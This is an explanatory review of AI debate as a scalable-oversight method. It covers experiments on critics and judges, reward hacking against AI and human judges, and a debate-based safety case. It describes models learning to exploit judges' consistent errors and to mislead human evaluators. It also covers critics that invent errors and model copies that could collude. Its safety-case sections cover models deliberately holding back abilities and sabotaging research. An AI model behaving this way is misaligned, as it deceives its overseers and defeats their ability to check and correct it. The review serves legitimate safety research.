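The second condition was that the judge checked the critic's objection. A good objection gives the judge something small to test, such as an input that makes a program fail or a grid that doesn't fit the proposed rule. Judges in the successful pairings ran these tests, but the gpt-oss judge did so much less often and mostly treated the objection as one more opinion to summarise. Adding a critic made this judge less likely to do its own checking.

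Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so these results don't show whether one condition alone would have been enough. For the programming problems, the figures on checking also come from small samples of transcripts.

Still, the conditions fit the earlier experiments well. Hiding a story from the judge guarantees that the debaters know more, and verified quotations leave the judge with much less to check. When everyone can see the mathematics or code, neither condition is guaranteed, and Kenton and colleagues' results were mixed. The people in Carro and colleagues' study gained about 10 points. Their debaters knew far more than they did, but they had little way to check what the debaters wrote.

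Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94 to 99% of cases. Adding a second consultant instead of a critic didn't close the gap on code, so the gain doesn't come simply from giving the judge more to read. The exchange of replies is central to the theory of debate, but in this experiment a single independent critique worked about as well and took less computation. Replies might matter more for questions with no quick test, or when developers use debate to train the debaters, but Elasky and colleagues tried neither.

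With the critic's help, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, but they rejected right answers about as often as they did without it. If developers use the verdicts as rewards, reducing wrong approvals is more useful than reducing wrong rejections, because approving a wrong answer teaches the model to produce more like it.

However, judges in the successful pairings ended up within 3 points of the critic's own macro-F1, so an overseer could have used the critic's verdict alone with almost the same result. A judge is useful because the critic might be dishonest, but this experiment didn't test that, because the critic always argued for the side it had picked. A dishonest critic could help a flawed program get approved by agreeing with the proposer, which would leave the judge no objection to check. Assigning one debater to oppose every answer prevents this, but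 it brings back the problem of capable debaters arguing against correct answers.

Elasky and colleagues suggest that before using debate, developers test whether their critic outperforms their judge and whether the judge will check what the critic writes. These tests would take little effort and would probably have predicted both of their failures. But they require questions with known answers, and a critic that outperforms the judge on programming problems may not do so on questions whose answers nobody can yet check.

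## Training AI against a judge, with and without a critic

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, but most of the experiments so far used it only to help a judge evaluate finished answers. In training, a model answers thousands of questions, and after each batch the developers adjust it so that the kinds of answer the judge accepted become more likely. This is a harder test for the judge, because accepting a wrong answer also makes the model more likely to write similar ones.

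Suppose that 20% of a model's answers to hard questions are right, 79% are plainly wrong, and 1% are wrong but written in a style the judge tends to accept. The judge accepts 80% of the right answers, 20% of the plainly wrong ones, and 90% of the wrong ones in that style. Its verdicts on this mixture are 79% accurate, and its bias toward that style lowers the accuracy by less than one percentage point. Now suppose that each round of training multiplies each kind of answer's share by the rate at which the judge accepts it, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

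| | Start | After 5 rounds | After 50 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers the judge accepts | 33% | 81% | 89% |
| Answers that are right | 20% | 91% | 5% |

The model first learns to be right, because right answers get much more reward than plainly wrong ones. Then it slowly learns the style, because that gets slightly more reward still. Real training algorithms are more complicated, but they push the model in the same direction. The judge's random errors did little harm here. It accepted a fifth of the plainly wrong answers, but these never got more reward than right ones. The damage came from an error with a pattern the model could learn.

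Reward hacking is earning high reward without doing the task properly. Researchers call it judge hacking when a model does this by exploiting a judge's errors.

### Training on human approval

The best-known evidence that this happens with human judges comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to train chatbots. People can't rate millions of answers, so developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict which answers people would approve of, and use its predictions as rewards.

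Wen and colleagues trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. For the stories, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about similar stories and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human verdicts on programs, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, which is roughly how their evaluators checked programs. They paid 45 people to judge answers from before and after training, allowing up to three minutes for each story question and ten for each program.

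| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after | Mistaken verdicts, before | Mistaken verdicts, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stories, verdicts on similar stories | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers after training, although the models barely got more of them right. In the first row, the evaluators ended up less accurate than chance. They spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and ran slightly more tests, so they don't seem to have been lazier. Models that Wen and colleagues trained on correct answers misled people far less often, so the problem seems to be what the training rewarded.

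These numbers now look less reliable than they did in 2024. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it had made honesty nearly impossible on the story task. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the training program cut them off after about 480. By GPT-4o's estimate, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer 86 to 88% of the questions. The reward models didn't see the stories. Because the model usually couldn't know the right answer and its grader couldn't check it, the model could learn little except how to sound convincing.

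Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena rewards, but used a newer model, gave it and the reward model the full stories, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. It is hard to tell which change was responsible. When they went back to the shortened stories but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet they still saw no reward hacking. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model, for which the code had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions.

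Wen and colleagues reply, in a section of *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, that people in a hurry can't read a long article to check each answer, so a reward model without the story is a realistic stand-in for them. They also say that training software commonly shortens long texts. Their point about the reward model is reasonable, because scalable oversight is meant for judges who can't check everything. But it is also meant for models that know more than their judges, and the model in this study usually knew almost as little as its judge. The 2024 result is good evidence of what a model learns when it can't find the true answer but can still win approval, but poor evidence of how much ordinary training teaches models to mislead people.

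### Adding a critic

A critic could help the judge notice a wrong answer before training rewards it. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) were the first to report that training models to debate made a judge more accurate, in their case at answering questions about a story the judge couldn't see. The most informative experiment since then is in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which Zachary Kenton, Lili Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in August 2026. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which the judge is another model.

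They trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they kept unchanged throughout. The judge could solve 67% of the held-out problems by itself. The model started slightly below that but soon overtook it. They compared three set-ups:

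- **No critic.** The solver writes a solution, and the judge decides whether its final answer is correct.
- **Critic.** Before the judge decides, a critic argues against the solution.
- **Critic and rebuttal.** The solver also gets to answer the critic.

The same model played solver and critic, with different instructions. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the two players split the reward in proportion to the votes. If six votes went to the solver, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. When training with the judge, Kenton and colleagues used the problems' known answers only to measure results. For comparison, they also trained a solver directly on those answers, which shows roughly how well the model could have done with a perfect judge.

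In a post about the paper, the DeepMind team says it would keep only the solver's first answer after training and discard the rest of the debate. The measure of success is therefore how often the solver is right on its own, whereas most earlier experiments measured how often the judge was right.

To track judge hacking, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely the judge's verdicts match the truth. Let TP be the number of right answers the judge accepts, FN the right answers it rejects, TN the wrong answers it rejects and FP the wrong answers it accepts. The coefficient is

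(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

It is 1 for a perfect judge, about 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 for one who is always wrong.

For example, suppose a solver gives 100 answers, of which 70 are right. Early in training, the judge accepts 63 of the right answers and 6 of the wrong ones, for a coefficient of 0.69. Later, the solver still gets 70 right, but the judge accepts 68 of those and 24 of the wrong ones. The solver's reward has risen because the judge now accepts 92 answers instead of 69, but the coefficient has dropped to 0.29. The judge's accuracy falls less, from 87% to 74%. The coefficient also falls if a critic makes the judge so cautious that it rejects right answers. A judge who accepted only 14 of the right answers and none of the wrong ones would score 0.26.

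Reward that rises while accuracy falls is a clearer sign of hacking than a falling judge coefficient, because the coefficient can also fall when a solver improves and its mistakes become harder to catch. Without a critic, the solver's accuracy rose and then fell, while its reward kept increasing and the judge's coefficient fell steadily. With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

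### Two points of accuracy, and why stability matters more

The headline result compares the highest accuracy each solver reached on held-out problems.

| Trained on | Peak accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Judge without a critic | 72.63% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.74% |
| True answers | 77.30% |

Training with the true answers peaked at 77.30%, compared with 74.74% for training against the weak judge with a critic and 72.63% without one. The critic therefore closed 2.11 points of the 4.67-point gap, or 45%. That percentage is rough because only one run used the true answers. If that run had peaked at 75.85%, the lower end of the estimated range, the critic would have closed 66% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues also put the probability that training with a critic reached the higher peak at 99.9%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem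 as independent.

Two points is a small gain, but comparing peaks makes the solver trained without a critic look better than it would be in practice. A developer can stop at the peak only by knowing which answers are right, and a developer who knew that would train on those answers and wouldn't need a judge. Otherwise, the developer sees only the reward, which keeps rising as the solver gets worse, as in the table with 50 rounds. A method that stays near its peak is therefore much more useful than one that reaches a similar peak and then collapses.

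Some of this stability might come from slower learning. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for the runs with a critic, and only half of each batch trained the solver. To see whether learning had stopped, they matched solvers and critics from different points in training against each other. Both improved early, but neither clearly improved after about 40% of the run. This suggests that learning had leveled off, though judge hacking could still appear in a much longer run.

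The transcripts fit the main explanation better. Without a critic, the solver increasingly wrote text aimed at the judge instead of the problem. One such habit appeared in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With a critic, the solver still skipped steps but didn't develop these habits, and the judge kept working through the solutions.

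Kenton and colleagues found another reason to worry about training without a critic. The solver trained on true answers earned much more reward on its training problems than on new ones, but the gap was much smaller for solvers trained against the judge. They suggest that a judge's weakness may be similar across problems, while mathematical skill is more specific. If they are right, training gives false answers an advantage they don't have in a single debate, because the solver has to work out each true answer separately but can reuse a trick that fools the judge on problems it has never seen.

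They also tried two simpler remedies. Having the judge choose the better of two solutions led to faster hacking. Making the solver write in short numbered steps eventually led to worse hacking than the ordinary set-up.

### When the critic misleads the judge

The critic can hack the judge too. In early runs, the judge favoured length, much as voters on LMArena do, so the critic wrote longer and longer critiques. It soon won almost every case, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think this probably happens in debate training unless developers restrict the players.

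A solver learns from the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers. If the judge accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, that difference is 60 percentage points. If the critic wins nearly every time, the judge might accept 3% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones. The difference is then only one point, which random variation across eight votes can easily hide.

To fix this, Kenton and colleagues penalised critiques over a word limit, set at 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs. The limit kept the game balanced, although at 150 words the critic was already becoming more aggressive and sometimes dominated. It also means that a critic that has found a subtle mistake may not have room to explain it.

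Even with the limit, critics didn't become honest. They were instructed to confirm correct solutions, but they earned reward only when the judge turned against the solver, so late in training they rarely conceded that a solution was correct. They pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but also quibbled about the wording of the problem. The DeepMind team accepts some of this. It cares mainly about whether the solver's first answer is right, and it compares the critic to a defence attorney, whose job is to make the strongest case whether or not the client is guilty. But it also calls many of the critic's tactics silly attempts to sway the judge, and lists them as perhaps the work's most pressing limitation.

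When Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's hidden reasoning and limited its written response to fewer than 50 words, the judge became much easier to hack. The set-up with a critic and a rebuttal was the most robust, followed by the critic alone, then no critic. With the rebuttal, the solver trained by this weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the one trained by the normal judge and a critic. The rebuttal had made no difference with the normal judge, so it seems to help by partly making up for a weaker one. This is encouraging for oversight, where the gap between judge and model may keep growing. The arguments themselves are less encouraging, because the critic often invented errors and the solver answered with accusations.

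Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update*, ran a similar experiment that showed the critic's role in the problem more clearly. They trained a Qwen3 model on competition mathematics, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. As Kenton and colleagues also found, training with a critic made the solver more accurate than training with the judge alone. But the judge became worse during training, mostly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly. In the version with four turns, it often agreed at first and criticized the solution only in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The same problem developed more slowly with a stronger judge.

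The solver kept improving even though the judge got worse. Wells and colleagues suggest that the solver still had reason to give its best answer even when the judge would probably reject it. Their training method also helps explain the improvement. It compared each solution's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem, so a harsh judge can still train the solver if it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. For example, if the judge's acceptance rate falls from 60% to 15% for right answers and from 10% to 5% for wrong ones, right answers still earn more than the average.

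Wells and colleagues blame two features of their rules for the critic's behaviour. The critic earned reward only for getting solutions rejected, not for being honest, and it always had the last word. Possible fixes include penalising the critic heavily when the solver shows that a criticism is baseless, and having both sides give their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether such fixes would produce a robust method or just a series of subtler failures.

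Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two results mainly to the starting models. The Qwen model had already nearly mastered its problems, and its judge could already grade them well, so Wells and colleagues limited how much the model could reason. The Gemini model still had much to learn about both solving and criticising. Length may also matter. Each turn in the Qwen debates could run to 768 tokens (very roughly 500 words), over three times the longest critique allowed in the Gemini runs. The two teams' findings are closer than their main results imply, since Kenton and colleagues also saw critics take over until they limited critique length. The Qwen result is also more tentative, because it comes from a single run of each set-up on one set of problems.

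### Does the critic have to learn?

The theoretical case for debate depends on a critic that adapts, because a solver could eventually learn what a fixed critic misses. But training both is slower and less stable than training the solver alone, so it matters whether the critic has to learn.

*Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026), from the research group Arcadia Alignment, tested this without training any models. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each of 28 problems and 50 critiques of each solution. They then picked the solution the judge rated highest from a set of up to 20. Larger sets give more chances to find a solution that fools the judge, so increasing the size imitates longer training. On programming problems, larger sets made the chosen solutions more convincing to the judge but less accurate. Adding a critic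 reversed the decline in accuracy. But picking the most damaging of ten critiques, which imitates training the critic, was no better than using an ordinary one.

By contrast, Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a critic that didn't learn was no better than no critic. Choosing among 20 solutions applies less optimization pressure than a full training run, and Gould and colleagues say a trained critic might matter only once the solver has learned to get past an ordinary one. That would explain why the two results differ, but nobody has tested it directly.

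A further experiment by Kenton and colleagues suggests that the harder part for the critic was getting the judge to accept the truth, not recognising it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* had found that an untrained critic helps only when it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic to do this using the true answers, and it learned well. When they instead rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from or too hard to change.

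### A safety case based on debate

A company that wants to use a model trained this way for work that people can't fully check would need to explain why good results in training make the model safe to use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines such an explanation. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. The agent works in an isolated datacentre for about 12 hours and sends back a paper, and then the company resets the datacentre.

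The argument needs four claims to be true. The table shows how the training experiments bear on them.

| Claim | Evidence so far | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training has found nearly the best strategies for both debaters | Solver and critic stopped improving in the Gemini runs | The model may have avoided some strategies on purpose |
| Debaters who play this well are nearly always correct | A critic raised accuracy in mathematics | Questions without answer keys, and errors the judge makes consistently |
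| The model stays as accurate once in use | None from these experiments | Trials of continued training during use |
| The errors that remain can't cause a disaster | None from these experiments | A very low error rate, and errors the model can't coordinate |

The gap in the first row is called exploration hacking. Training can only reinforce what a model tries. If a model never uses a certain counterargument, to keep people from learning about it, its reward will level off just as it would if the model had run out of improvements. Kenton and colleagues tested a mild version of this by instructing the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy peaked at about the usual level. But that solver had no goal of its own to protect. If a model was determined never to give its best answer, training could not reinforce that answer. The DeepMind team adds that an already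 misaligned model could have its two copies work together to fool the judge.

On the second claim, Buhl and colleagues expect a judge's random errors to cancel out over training, and worry only about consistent ones. In the experiments, both solvers and critics found and exploited consistent errors, which supports that worry. Carro and colleagues also cite theoretical work showing that such errors could let dishonest debaters win, though more varied panels of judges might reduce the risk. Mathematics is a favourable case because a flaw in a proof is usually a definite mistake, whereas a flaw in a research plan may be a matter of judgement.

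The second claim also depends on the debate rules. Buhl and colleagues had in mind prover-estimator debate, which works only for questions with stable arguments. The Gemini and Qwen experiments used an ordinary critic instead. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, did train models in prover-estimator debate, on questions about long stories. The models did not become truthful, and settled on strategies that exploited the estimator or conveyed nothing useful. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn through training. But their model had only about a billion parameters, and before training it sometimes failed to state a valid probability. A larger model might do better, so this is only weak evidence against the method.

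The fourth claim is partly arithmetic. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and sabotage requires at least 20 bad ones. If 0.5% of its actions are bad and the errors are independent, the chance of 20 or more is about 1 in 3 million. If 2% are bad, the chance is about even. The best solver trained with a critic was wrong on about 25% of the held-out problems. Most of those errors were presumably honest mistakes, but Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about every error because nobody has a good way to tell which ones are harmful. By that standard, 25% is far too high.

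Errors might not be independent either. An average of 0.5% over 100 such runs allows 500 bad actions, and a scheming model could save them all for one run. The sketch relies on the resets to stop runs from coordinating and on continued training to catch a model that starts behaving differently. It would also put each finished paper through several debates and use the paper only if it passed all of them. If a false paper has a 10% chance of passing each debate, and the debates are independent, its chance of passing three is 0.1%. But if it passes because of a consistent error by the judge, it will probably pass all three.

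Buhl and colleagues say the argument isn't strong with current techniques, and they limit it to settings where a few errors do little harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects more broadly that AI safety cases are mostly attempts to justify systems that developers have already built. In industries with a long record of using safety cases, engineers work on them throughout a system's life and use them to change the design.

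Exploration hacking may be the most important gap to close, since a model that holds back could make all the other training results look better than they are. Buhl and colleagues suggest studying models built to hold back. If debate training brought out the hidden ability, or a test detected that the model was earning less reward than it could, the first claim would have some direct support.
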